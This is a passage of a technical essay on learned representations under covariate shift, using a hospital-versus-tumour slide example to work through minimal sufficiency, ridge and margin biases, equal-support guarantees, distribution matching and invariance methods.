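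p_source(y|z) = p(y|x) = p_target(y|z) for every x with f(x) = z.

Suppose also that the source contains every kind of input that occurs in the target, that the head can represent any function of Z, that training optimizes only for fit, and that data are unlimited. The head then learns the correct p(y|z) for every input in the target. The source has tumour and healthy slides from both hospitals, so the head learns that A makes no difference once C is fixed. This holds whether A and C agree on 90% of slides or on 99.9%.

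With limited data the hospital bit has a price. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the true rule is among those the model can express, fitting the model to source data alone is as good on the target as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The extra error on the target shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

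where n is the number of source examples, and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T describe how precisely source and target examples would pin down the model's parameters. For linear regression with noisy labels, these are the covariance matrices of the features, up to a factor that cancels. If tumour and hospital have a correlation of 0.9 in the source and none in the target, the trace is 2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 10.5. For a head that receives only the tumour component it is 1. The head with the hospital bit needs about ten times as many slides for the same accuracy, but it gets there. Errors that persist however many slides the laboratory collects need another explanation, and each of the other conditions can fail.

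### A theorem about minimal representations

Zhou and colleagues compare the minimal sufficient statistic under their balanced ideal distribution, T_ideal, with the one under the training distribution, T_train. They prove that if the two distributions differ only by covariate shift, then

H_train(T_train | T_ideal) = 0.

On the training inputs, T_ideal determines T_train. Because T_ideal is sufficient under the ideal distribution, inputs with the same value of T_ideal have the same p(y|x). The labelling rule is the same in training, so T_ideal is sufficient there too. T_train is minimal there, so by definition it is a function of every sufficient representation, including T_ideal.

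When the training inputs have the same support as the ideal ones, the argument also works in reverse, so T_train is minimal sufficient under the ideal distribution. A strong correlation between hospital and tumour is not enough to put the hospital into the minimal representation.

If the training distribution has smaller support than the ideal distribution, the entropy can be zero in training but positive under the ideal distribution. Zhou and colleagues identify two problems that can result. First, T_train may contain a nuisance that accompanies the core feature in every training example. If hospital and tumour always coincide in training, T_train = A satisfies the theorem because C determines A there, even though A carries a full bit of information beyond C on balanced slides. Second, T_train may miss a core feature. Suppose the label is 1 for both carcinoma and lymphoma, but the training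 archive contains no lymphomas. A representation that records only carcinoma is then minimal sufficient in training but misses every lymphoma elsewhere. A frozen encoder may still record lymphoma, but the head has no examples for learning its weight.

Zhou and colleagues produced both failures with a small network trained to predict a digit from a string of letters and numbers. When one case of the rule never arose in the last part of the training strings, accuracy was 99.9% on similar strings and 14.7% on strings where it did. When a marked part of each training string gave away the answer, accuracy was 100% with the marker and 10.3%, about chance, without it.

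Zhou and colleagues use "redundant" only for features that T_ideal determines, such as a second copy of the tumour bit, whereas other writers use it for all the leftover information I(X;Z|Y). Zhou and colleagues call the hospital bit spurious because tumour status does not determine it under the ideal distribution. By that definition, the bit is spurious even in a population where it is correlated with nothing and does no harm.

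The theorem describes minimal representations but does not show that training produces them. Zhou and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood approximates a minimal sufficient statistic, but they rely partly on the disputed compression phase of network training. A head on a frozen encoder receives the hospital bit even if a minimal representation would omit it.

### Combinations that never occur in the source

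Suppose every tumour slide in the source comes from hospital 1 and every healthy slide from hospital 0. A head that follows C and a head that follows A would both make no errors on the source. On a balanced target, the head that follows C still has 0% error, but the one that follows A has 50%. More source slides of the same kind would not help, because the two rules agree on all of them.

The excess information also cannot be detected from the source data. In the source, Z = (C, A) takes only the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half of the time, so it has 1 bit of entropy, all of it about the label. The leftover information, I(X;Z|Y), is therefore zero and the encoder counts as minimal, so a laboratory would find no problem even if it measured this quantity perfectly on its own slides. On the balanced target, the same encoder has 1 bit of leftover information.

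Unlabelled slides from the target do not show which rule will still work there either. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which the inputs are points in a square and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points only in the other two. Predicting 1 for the upper half is always correct in both populations, but predicting 1 for the left half is correct for every source point and wrong for every target point. Height has the same distribution in both populations, and so does horizontal position, so comparing these distributions gives no reason to prefer either rule.

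The rule a head learns may then depend on the arbitrary scale of the encoder's outputs. If the encoder outputs tumour status c and hospital a, each coded as −1 or +1, many linear heads fit the source perfectly. Least-squares training by gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, ½ on each, and its score is exactly 0 when c and a disagree. If the encoder outputs 1.1a instead of a, the hospital term supplies 55% of the score and determines its sign whenever c and a disagree, so the error on a balanced target is 50%.

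A small sample can have this problem even if the population does not. If hospital and tumour status agree on 99.9% of slides, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no slide where they differ.

### An encoder that loses some of the label

Now let every combination occur, but let the encoder blur the tumour. The label y and hospital a are −1 or +1, each equally often, with a correlation of 0.9, so they agree on 95% of source slides. The encoder outputs

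z₁ = y + noise, z₂ = a,

where the noise is normal with variance 1 and independent of y and a. It stands for folds, blur and other properties of the image that the encoder mixes up with tumour. The image itself still determines the label.

A least-squares head chooses the weights that minimise the average of (y − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives

2w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9,

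where the 2 is the variance of z₁, half from the label and half from the noise. The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.16 and w₂ ≈ 0.76. When hospital and tumour status disagree, the hospital nearly always wins, so the head is wrong on 5% of source slides and on half of a balanced target.

| Head | Error in source | Error on balanced target |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour component z₁ alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Least squares on z₁ and z₂ | 5.0% | 50.0% |
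| Best possible head on z₁ and z₂ | 4.0% | 34.4% |

The last row shows that least squares accounts for only part of the problem. The most accurate head for the source combines the evidence from both components correctly, but it makes more than twice as many errors on the target as a head without access to the hospital information. A laboratory that compared the three heads on held-out source slides would choose the wrong one for the target.

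What has changed is p(y|z). For a vector with z₁ = 1 and a = −1, the probability of tumour is 28% in the source and 88% in the balanced target. Johansson and colleagues give the general formula, which for discrete inputs is

p_target(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p_target(x) / Σ p_target(x),

with both sums over the inputs x that the encoder maps to z. The result is an average of p(y|x) over a pile of images, weighted by how common each image is. If the images in the pile have different labels, a change in p(x) changes the average. A covariate shift in the images has then become a change of labelling rule for the head, which sees only Z.

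Johansson and colleagues note that p(y|z) is guaranteed to stay the same under every possible shift only if the encoder is invertible, so that each pile holds a single image. For one particular label, this condition is stricter than necessary. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), which discusses their argument, points out that invertibility implies sufficiency, and sufficiency is enough, because every image in a pile then has the same p(y|x). Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, likewise keep p(y|z) fixed by assuming a representation that is sufficient in both populations, and they add an error term for learned representations that are not fully sufficient.

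How much harm the loss does depends on its size. For noise of variance σ² and correlation ρ, the least-squares weights are

w₁ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + σ²), w₂ = ρσ²/(1 − ρ² + σ²).

With a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weights become 0.66 and 0.31, and the error on the balanced target falls to 2.4%. With no noise, the weight on the hospital is zero. The leftover information causes errors here because it substitutes for label information that the encoder has lost.

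### A head too simple for the rule

The encoder Z = (A, B), where B records whether tumour status and hospital differ, loses no information. If A and B are coded as −1 or +1, the label is y = −ab in every population, with no noise.

A linear head cannot multiply a by b. If tumours make up half of the slides and each hospital supplies half, the least-squares weight on b is zero and the weight on a is the correlation between hospital and label. That weight is 0.8 in a source population where hospital and label agree on 90% of slides, 0 in a balanced population and −0.8 in a population where they disagree on 90%, although the labelling rule is the same in all three. The head trained on the source predicts the label from the hospital alone, so its error rate is 10% in the source, 50% in the balanced population and 90% in the third.

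Statisticians call a model misspecified if it cannot express the true rule. Its best fit is a compromise, and p(x) determines which inputs that compromise favours. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting each source example by p_target(x)/p_source(x) so that the fit suits the target distribution. As Jiao and colleagues recount, Shimodaira also showed that unweighted likelihood is more efficient when the model is correctly specified. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* also distinguishes between misspecified and correctly specified models.

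For a balanced target, slides on which hospital and tumour status disagree get a weight of 5 and the others get 0.56. The weighted head doesn't use the hospital, but it can't detect tumours either. A head with the product ab as an extra input would have solved the problem without weights. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, so 1,000 source slides with these weights give about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) adds that the best strength of correction depends on factors that aren't known in advance, including the noise level and how badly the model is misspecified.

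### A penalty on large weights

Suppose now that the encoder records the tumour perfectly, in a form that a linear head can use, but records the hospital on a larger scale:

z₁ = y, z₂ = 5a.

The correlation between y and a is again 0.9. Long vectors and small datasets invite overfitting, so practitioners usually add a ridge penalty to the loss, λ(w₁² + w₂²), which discourages large weights. With λ = 1, the equations for the best weights are

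2w₁ + 4.5w₂ = 1

4.5w₁ + 26w₂ = 4.5,

which give w₁ ≈ 0.18 and w₂ ≈ 0.14. Since z₂ is five times as large as a, the hospital contributes 0.71 to the score and the tumour only 0.18. The head follows the hospital although the tumour component is a perfect copy of the label.

The head relies on the hospital component because training penalises large weights. To produce a score of 1, the head needs a weight of 1 on the tumour component, with a penalty of 1, but only 0.2 on the hospital component, with a penalty of 0.04. Relying on the hospital component gets one slide in twenty wrong, but these errors add less to the training objective than the larger weight would.

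| Fit | Tumour's contribution | Hospital's contribution | Error on balanced target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Penalty of 1, hospital rescaled to ±1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0% |
| Penalty of 1, whitened components | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

Whitening, in the last row, transforms the vector so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A penalty of λ = 1 is heavy. In this example, the hospital outweighs the tumour only if λ exceeds about 0.22, but this threshold falls to 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99.

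Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this happens with vectors of any length. In whitened coordinates, the ridge penalty on each direction is its squared weight divided by that direction's original variance, so directions in which the vectors vary a lot are penalised less. All the representations they examined had very uneven variances. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on the Waterbirds photographs, and fitted penalised linear heads to its final layer. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Rescaling each component separately was enough in the two-component example, but here it left worst-group accuracy about 10 points lower than no preprocessing did, presumably because the components of a real vector are correlated. On MultiNLI, a language task where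 negation words are the nuisance, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the spurious features being the high-variance ones, which is not always true.

The laboratory cannot avoid the problem by tuning the penalty on source data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure how far a linear model relies on a nuisance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, such as putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. The expected reliance is zero without a penalty, rises as the penalty grows, and falls again only when the penalty is so large that the outputs themselves shrink. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new source data lies in the range where reliance is positive and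 still rising, provided that there is enough data relative to the number of features and that the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance. The penalty helps in the source because it limits the damage from noisy labels, and the background is a useful clue as long as boats keep appearing on blue water.

### What gradient training adds

Setting the penalty to zero does not always remove the preference for small weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a model with many more random features than training examples behaves like a linear regression with a penalty, even when the model itself has none. Similarly, if some linear head classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss gradually moves the direction of the weights toward that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the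 correct side.

With only the two components y and 5a, that classifier is harmless. The smallest weights that satisfy its constraints, w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1, are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it ignores 5a. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from the same observation and found two reasons why real classifiers still rely on backgrounds when the object's shape determines the label.

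One reason a classifier relies on the nuisance is geometric. In real data, core features are spread over many components, and in the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, separating more examples took larger weights. The few examples that contradict the nuisance can be separated by themselves with smaller weights. Using the nuisance for the majority and a small correction for the exceptions therefore takes less total weight than using the core features for everything. For a nuisance of −1 or +1, the researchers prove that its weight is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for all examples. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the nuisance turns a score of 1 into −0.6 or lower.

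A model can also fit the exceptions, the training examples where the nuisance disagrees with the label, without using core features. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with one component equal to the label, a nuisance ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 components of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data where the nuisance agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the nuisance for most training examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. Puli and colleagues also prove that if a linear model has fewer components than examples and gives every example the same margin, it uses only the component that equals the label. They therefore attribute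 the error to the preference for large margins rather than a lack of information about the label.

The other reason is that training can be slow to correct an early reliance on the nuisance. In the example with components y and 5a, if the weights start at zero, the first gradient step moves them in proportion to 1 and 4.5, so the hospital's contribution to the score is 22.5 times the tumour's. Later steps correct this, but the gradients become tiny as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, even where the max-margin classifier ignores the nuisance, the nuisance's share of the score may shrink only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly the stronger the correlation. At a rate of 1/ln t, the share that remains after 1,000 steps is halved only by step 1,000,000. To isolate the effect, they copied the majority examples in the training data until these outnumbered the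 exceptions ten to one. This does not change the max-margin classifier, but neural networks trained on the data relied more on the nuisance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that, for the nuisance to be learned first, its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the strength of the core feature, where α is the proportion of examples in which nuisance and label agree. With strengths of 5 and 1 and 95% agreement, the condition is met because 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which is greater than 1.

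Neural networks, whether used as heads or as the encoder, also favour features that are simple to compute. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' score for ranking positive examples above negative ones at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest feature reduced it to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

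LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, much as tumour status does in Z = (A, B), and a third input is a simple nuisance that usually matches the label. The network learns the nuisance first, and as this learned feature strengthens, the network learns the true rule more slowly. If exceptions, where the nuisance and label disagree, become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the nuisance. When exceptions remain a constant proportion of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but never unlearns the nuisance.

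Theorists disagree about how general this is. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent favours shortcuts when it uses the whole dataset at each step, but favours core features when it uses small random batches, because the randomness eventually dislodges the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse training in batches, but their theorem covers a limited training time and requires batches so large that little randomness remains. Both results may therefore be right.

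The amount of data also affects which feature the head uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and its exceptions. Suppose the tumour rule takes 200 bits more to describe than the hospital rule. If the hospital rule is right on 90% of slides, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per slide, so the tumour rule becomes the shorter description after about 430 slides. If the hospital rule is right on 99%, the change happens after about 2,500 slides. In experiments on partly synthetic data, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also predicts the opposite switch when a nuisance is harder to describe than the core feature, with the head ignoring the nuisance when there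 are few slides and starting to use it when there are more.

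## Is minimality what protects against covariate shift?

A head that receives only Z = C cannot rely on the hospital, however few slides it learns from and however heavily it penalizes large weights. But minimality is stricter than safety under covariate shift requires. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) gives two conditions for a representation to be guaranteed safe: it must allow the best possible predictions in every population, and its support must be the same in every population. Leftover information can stay if the support remains the same across populations.

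### The worst head that fits the source

The theorem considers a collection of populations, such as hospitals, any of which may serve as source or target. The encoder stays fixed while someone trains a head on unlimited data from a source s. The result is a head with the lowest possible risk there, where risk means average loss. Several heads may tie for the lowest risk, and source data cannot separate them. Ruan and colleagues therefore score an encoder by the tied head that does worst in the target t, averaged over all pairs of populations:

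worst-case risk of Z = average over (s, t) of max risk_t(h),

where the maximum runs over all heads h with the lowest risk on s. When hospital and tumour always coincide in the source, for example, the score counts the head that follows A, not the one that follows C.

One assumption is that the best prediction for an input is the same in every population where that input occurs. If the head outputs probabilities and is scored with log loss, this is the ordinary covariate shift assumption. If only the yes-or-no answer is scored, the label probabilities may differ between populations as long as the most likely label stays the same.

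The other main assumption is that the same set of best predictions occurs in every population. For yes-or-no answers, this means that every hospital has some tumour slides and some healthy ones. For probabilities it is much stricter, because if one hospital has slides with a 70% chance of tumour, all the others must have some too. The theorem also assumes that the head can be any function of Z and that X and Z are discrete.

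### Same support in every population

Under these assumptions, Z has the lowest possible worst-case risk if and only if

1. a single head on Z can reach the lowest average risk over all populations that is possible from X, and
2. the support of p(z|d) is the same for every population d.

With such a representation, a head trained on any one population performs as well on the target population as the best predictor trained on the target's own images.

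The proof first shows that the worst-case risk is at least the risk of the best predictor on X, because no head on Z can beat that predictor. An encoder that assigns one vector to each best prediction reaches this lower bound. For yes-or-no answers, it maps each slide to either a tumour vector or a healthy vector, and both vectors occur at every hospital.

Suppose an encoder meets both conditions. All inputs that share a vector z must have the same best prediction, since otherwise any head would be wrong for some of them. The best prediction at z is therefore the same in every population, and a head with the lowest risk on the source must make that prediction at every z that occurs there. Because the supports are equal, the same vectors occur in the target, so every head that ties for the lowest source risk also has the lowest possible risk on the target.

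Conversely, an encoder that violates the first condition has lost label information and cannot reach the floor. If it violates the second, some vector z occurs in one population t but not in another population s. The head's output at z does not affect the risk on s, so one of the tied heads predicts wrongly at z. The worst-case score uses that head for the pair (s, t), which raises the average above the floor.

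The supports must be equal only because every population can be either the source or the target. For a fixed source and target, the same argument works as long as the source's support contains the target's.

### Minimality is stricter than necessary

If each population in the tissue example mixes slides from both hospitals and includes all four combinations of tumour status and hospital, Z = (C, A) has the same support in every population. It is then as safe as Z = C, although it holds one bit of leftover information on balanced slides. If each population is instead a single hospital, a head trained at hospital 0 gets no vectors with A = 1, and the worst of the tied heads is wrong on every slide from hospital 1. The encoder is the same in both cases, and so is the amount of information in its output for any given mix of slides.

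Unlike A, the dividing cells M from the earlier example can be safe to include even when each population is a single hospital. Z = (C, M) is safe if M occurs in some tumour slides and some healthy slides at each hospital. This holds even if M is present in 5% of slides at one hospital and 40% at the other, in which case Z contains some information about the hospital.

The encoder with two piles is a minimal sufficient representation of a label that the image determines. Minimality therefore enforces equal support if it holds over all the populations together, but not if it holds only on the source, as Zhou and colleagues' case of a hospital that always coincides with the tumour showed. Ruan and colleagues remark that removing as much information as possible "seems to be unnecessary" for matching supports.

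The theorem assumes an unrestricted, perfectly fitted head and considers the worst of the tied heads. Both idealisations limit its use in a laboratory. Because of the first, the theorem permits leftover information that does harm in practice. The heavily penalised head of the previous section followed the hospital even with all four combinations in the source, because it was not such a head. The second can make the theorem too pessimistic, because the worst tied head may behave absurdly at unseen vectors, whereas a real head usually treats similar vectors alike. Vectors from a new scanner that lie close to the old ones may therefore cause no errors, even if none of them occurred in the source.

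### Matching whole distributions can do harm

Many earlier methods trained encoders so that Z had the same distribution in the source and the target, not just the same support. Their justification was a bound that Johansson and colleagues set out as

target error ≤ source error + distance between the populations + λ,

where λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single head in the chosen class can reach. Training can reduce the first two terms. The third depends on target labels, which nobody has, and it may grow unnoticed as the encoder changes.

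*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an encoder raises λ from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so one rule is right in both populations. The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, so both populations now fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. But in the source the label is now 1 above ½, and in the target it is 1 below ½. At each point, any head is wrong in exactly one population, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Although the encoded populations have equal supports, the encoder violates the first condition of the theorem because it merges inputs with different labels.

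Matching also fails when labels are more common in one population than in the other. If Z has the same distribution in both, a head calls the same share of slides tumours in both. Suppose tumours make up 50% of slides at a cancer centre and 10% at a screening clinic. The two error rates must then add up to at least 40%, even though Z = C would make no errors and has equal supports. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers imperfect matching,

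source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y and d_Z are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two populations' labels and between their representations, and d_Y is at least d_Z. The bound is loose, as they acknowledge, and for this example it guarantees a total of only 7%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the same conclusion and calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. The alternative in that paper is to match the distribution of Z separately for each label.

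Zhao and colleagues also trained a matching method on three digit-image datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell. Source accuracy kept improving, so someone monitoring only that would have kept training.

Distance between distributions is also a poor guide to how difficult a shift is. Johansson and colleagues compared two artificial pairs of populations. The source covered the whole target in the first pair but not in the second. A standard distance between distributions was smaller for the second pair, although only the first can be solved from source data. Their measure of missing support was 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

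### No guarantee without knowledge of the target

Checking for equal support requires some knowledge of the target. Ruan and colleagues prove that an encoder chosen from source data alone cannot reliably beat a constant encoder, which gives every image the same vector, so the head predicts the most common source label for every image.

Suppose the most common source label is "healthy" and the chosen encoder has lower error than the constant on some target made up of images absent from the source. The head must then predict "tumour" for at least one image x outside the source. Now consider another target in which a share 1 − δ of the examples are x, labelled "healthy", and the rest follow the source. This label is consistent with the source because x never occurs there. With a deterministic encoder, the head is wrong at least 1 − δ of the time and the constant at most δ of the time. The constant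 therefore has lower error for every δ below ½, so for each target that favours the encoder there are infinitely many that favour the constant.

The result does not establish how likely the bad targets are. A hospital where nearly every slide looks like a tumour but is healthy is mathematically possible but implausible. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why methods for unseen populations had failed to beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks. The result does at least show that any guarantee requires information beyond the source data, such as unlabelled target images or knowledge of which features are core.

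### Captions and two penalties

A large unlabelled collection can supply some of that knowledge. Let A now stand for an augmentation of the input x, such as a crop or a caption, drawn from p(A|x). Ruan and colleagues call an augmentation domain-agnostic if the same set of distributions p(A|x) occurs in every population. They prove that, with such an augmentation, an encoder that maximises I(A;Z) while keeping the support of Z equal across populations is safe for every label the augmentation preserves. An augmentation preserves a label if any two inputs with the same p(A|x) have the same best prediction.

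Captions come close to meeting this condition. A photograph and a sketch of the same kind of dog may well get the same caption, whereas a crop of a sketch is still recognisably a sketch. Captions don't fully meet the condition because some mention that the picture is a sketch.

The equal-support constraint is hard to impose directly, so Ruan and colleagues replace it with a penalty and maximise

I(A;Z) − λB.

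One choice for B is I(Z;D), the information Z holds about the population D. Older methods train a classifier to predict D from Z and train the encoder to make the classifier fail. Ruan and colleagues avoid the extra classifier by comparing each image with the others in its training batch. Their contrastive adversarial domain (CAD) penalty is high if the images with the most similar vectors come from the same population.

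The other choice is the entropy H(Z), which for a deterministic encoder with discrete outputs equals I(X;Z), the compression term of the information bottleneck. H(Z) is never smaller than I(Z;D), so reducing it also limits the information Z carries about the population, and nobody has to record where each image came from. But it also removes differences between images within a population. In the paper's tests, H(Z) was more sensitive than CAD to the choice of λ.

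### The experiments of 2022

The first tests used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Ruan and colleagues trained encoders on labelled images in all four styles and treated the dataset as the whole population. To approximate the worst tied head, they added target images with deliberately wrong labels to the source data, at a weight small enough (0.00001) that the head still fitted the source. Both penalties greatly improved the worst-case result. With CAD, the average log likelihood in the target was −0.8, or a typical probability of 45% for the correct label. When they left the target style out of the encoder's training, the average log likelihood fell to −4.2, or a typical probability of 1.5%.

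They then repeated the comparison with separate test images and ordinary heads. Average target accuracy was 95.9% without a penalty and 96.7% with CAD, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty. Leaving out the target style reduced accuracy to 82.6%, so access to labelled target images mattered far more than the penalty.

The type of augmentation also made a large difference. Crops and colour changes gave an accuracy of 90.1% on the source and 61.7% on the target. An artificial augmentation that replaced each image with another of the same class, in any style, gave 96.9% and 96.7%. That augmentation uses the labels, so it shows what an ideal augmentation could achieve.

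Ruan and colleagues ran a more realistic test on DomainBed, a benchmark that leaves out one population at a time. They froze CLIP, trained a small added network on the remaining populations with or without CAD, and fitted a linear head. The table gives accuracy averaged over five datasets for the smaller of two CLIP models. The columns differ in how they chose the training settings.

| Encoder | Settings chosen with target labels (%) | Settings chosen on source data (%) |
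|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| CLIP with added network | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| CLIP with added network and CAD | 66.2 | 63.5 |

The penalty added about 1 point when target labels guided the choice of settings, and almost nothing otherwise. Ruan and colleagues defend using target labels this way as closer to their theory, which requires information about the target. But a laboratory without target labels can't choose settings this way, and when settings were chosen without them, both modified encoders did slightly worse than CLIP alone.

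DINO, which learned from crops and colour changes, averaged only 52.4% with CAD in the more favourable column. Ruan and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its captions, but CLIP also trained on far more images than DINO (400 million image–text pairs), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. Captions also didn't help everywhere, since the smaller CLIP model reached 29.6% on photographs from wildlife camera traps, while an ImageNet network with ordinary further training reached 53.0%.

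The last experiment tested the entropy penalty without targeting a particular task. Ruan and colleagues trained a network on top of a frozen, larger CLIP model, using 400 million image–text pairs from the public LAION collection. They then fitted a linear head on ImageNet and tested it on seven datasets with natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | Average of seven shifted datasets (%) |
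|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 75.2 | 52.6 |
| Added network, no penalty | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| Added network, entropy penalty | 74.2 | 51.3 |

The penalty improved accuracy on all seven shifted datasets, by more on average than on ImageNet itself. This is modest evidence that compression helps, but the original CLIP still did better than the models trained with and without the penalty. Ruan and colleagues suspect this is because of the quality of the LAION data and because they could not retrain CLIP itself.

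### What later work added

Compression can also remove too much. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) distinguish conditions that guarantee success in unseen populations from conditions that are necessary for it. The first kind includes equal distributions and sufficiently varied training data, which nobody can verify with only a few training populations. One necessary condition is that the encoder keeps all the information in the core features. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods for aligning populations are designed to meet the conditions that guarantee success, and may discard core information in the process. Their method aligns populations within subspaces to avoid this, and it outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks.

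Equal support is also useful for identifying stable features. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (2023) considers data with one hidden variable whose range is the same in every population and another whose range varies. If a component of Z must have the same range in every population, it cannot mix the two variables, provided the second variable's range varies enough. This requires data from many populations, which a single laboratory rarely has.

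Jiao and colleagues apply Shimodaira's weighting to z instead of x, so the distributions of Z do not have to match. This gives the correct target risk if Z is sufficient in both populations and the source covers the target. Discarding nuisances then makes learning more efficient. In the 90% population with a balanced target, weights based on (C, A) reduced 1,000 slides to the equivalent of 360. Tumours make up half of the slides in both populations, so weights based on C alone all equal 1 and all 1,000 slides count fully.

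Learning the weights also becomes easier in fewer dimensions. For functions of smoothness β, Jiao and colleagues improve the bound on the extra target error from roughly n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where the input has p dimensions and the representation has d. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 2⁵² times as much in 100. Real methods may do much better than these upper bounds, but the bounds support dropping nuisances to save data even where keeping them would be safe.

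### When colour adds information about the label

All these guarantees require that the best prediction for an image stays the same. Coloured MNIST, a popular test introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, violates this condition. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Some labels are flipped at random, and most digits are then coloured to match their recorded labels.

Suppose the shape agrees with the recorded label on 75% of training images and the colour on 85%. Shape alone then provides 0.19 bits about the label, colour alone 0.39 bits, and the two together 0.49 bits. Shape is not sufficient, because colour carries information about the random flips. The four combinations of shape and colour give four different label probabilities, so even a minimal sufficient representation must keep both. Stronger compression makes the problem worse, because an encoder that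 can keep only one binary feature retains the most information about the label by keeping colour.

When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is right 65% of the time, so the best predictor follows colour and reaches 85% training accuracy. If colour agrees with the label on only 10% of test images, that predictor's accuracy falls to 10%, while a head that used only shape would stay at 75%.

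The labelling rule p(y|x) changes between training and test in this dataset, so the shift is not covariate shift. For an image whose shape indicates a high digit and whose colour indicates a low one, the probability of the label "high" is 35% in training and 96% in the test. A failure on this dataset therefore does not count against the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, but it shows that compressing a representation on source data cannot remove a nuisance that helps predict the source labels.

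### Compression combined with invariance

Invariance training uses several training populations to find such nuisances. It looks for a representation on which one head is optimal in all of them. If colour agrees with the label on 80% of images in one population and 90% in another, the label probabilities given colour differ, so no single head that uses colour is optimal in both, and the method discards colour. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) reports that this improves on ordinary training by about 50 points on the original coloured MNIST. It makes no difference on a variant in which the shape contains all the label information, so that the change really is covariate shift.

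In the tissue example, a head with the score C + 0.5A and a threshold of 0.75 classifies all four combinations correctly, so it is optimal in every mix of the two hospitals and the invariance requirement does not exclude it. But if a third hospital's scanner produces A = 5, healthy slides get a score of 2.5 and the head classifies them as tumours. An entropy penalty excludes this head, because C alone gives the same accuracy with 1 bit of entropy, while (C, A) has 1.47 bits in the 90% population.

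Ahuja and colleagues prove when such a penalty works for linear classifiers. The core features must contain all the label information and separate the two classes by a gap, and the training populations must cover the core features' range in the target. In training, the nuisance must be a linear function of the core features plus independent, bounded noise. Relying on the nuisance then adds this noise to the classifier's output, which raises its entropy without improving predictions. The penalty works even if the nuisance takes new values in the target. If the training data already cover every combination of core and nuisance features, ordinary training succeeds without the penalty. If the core features take new values in the target, no method can guarantee success.

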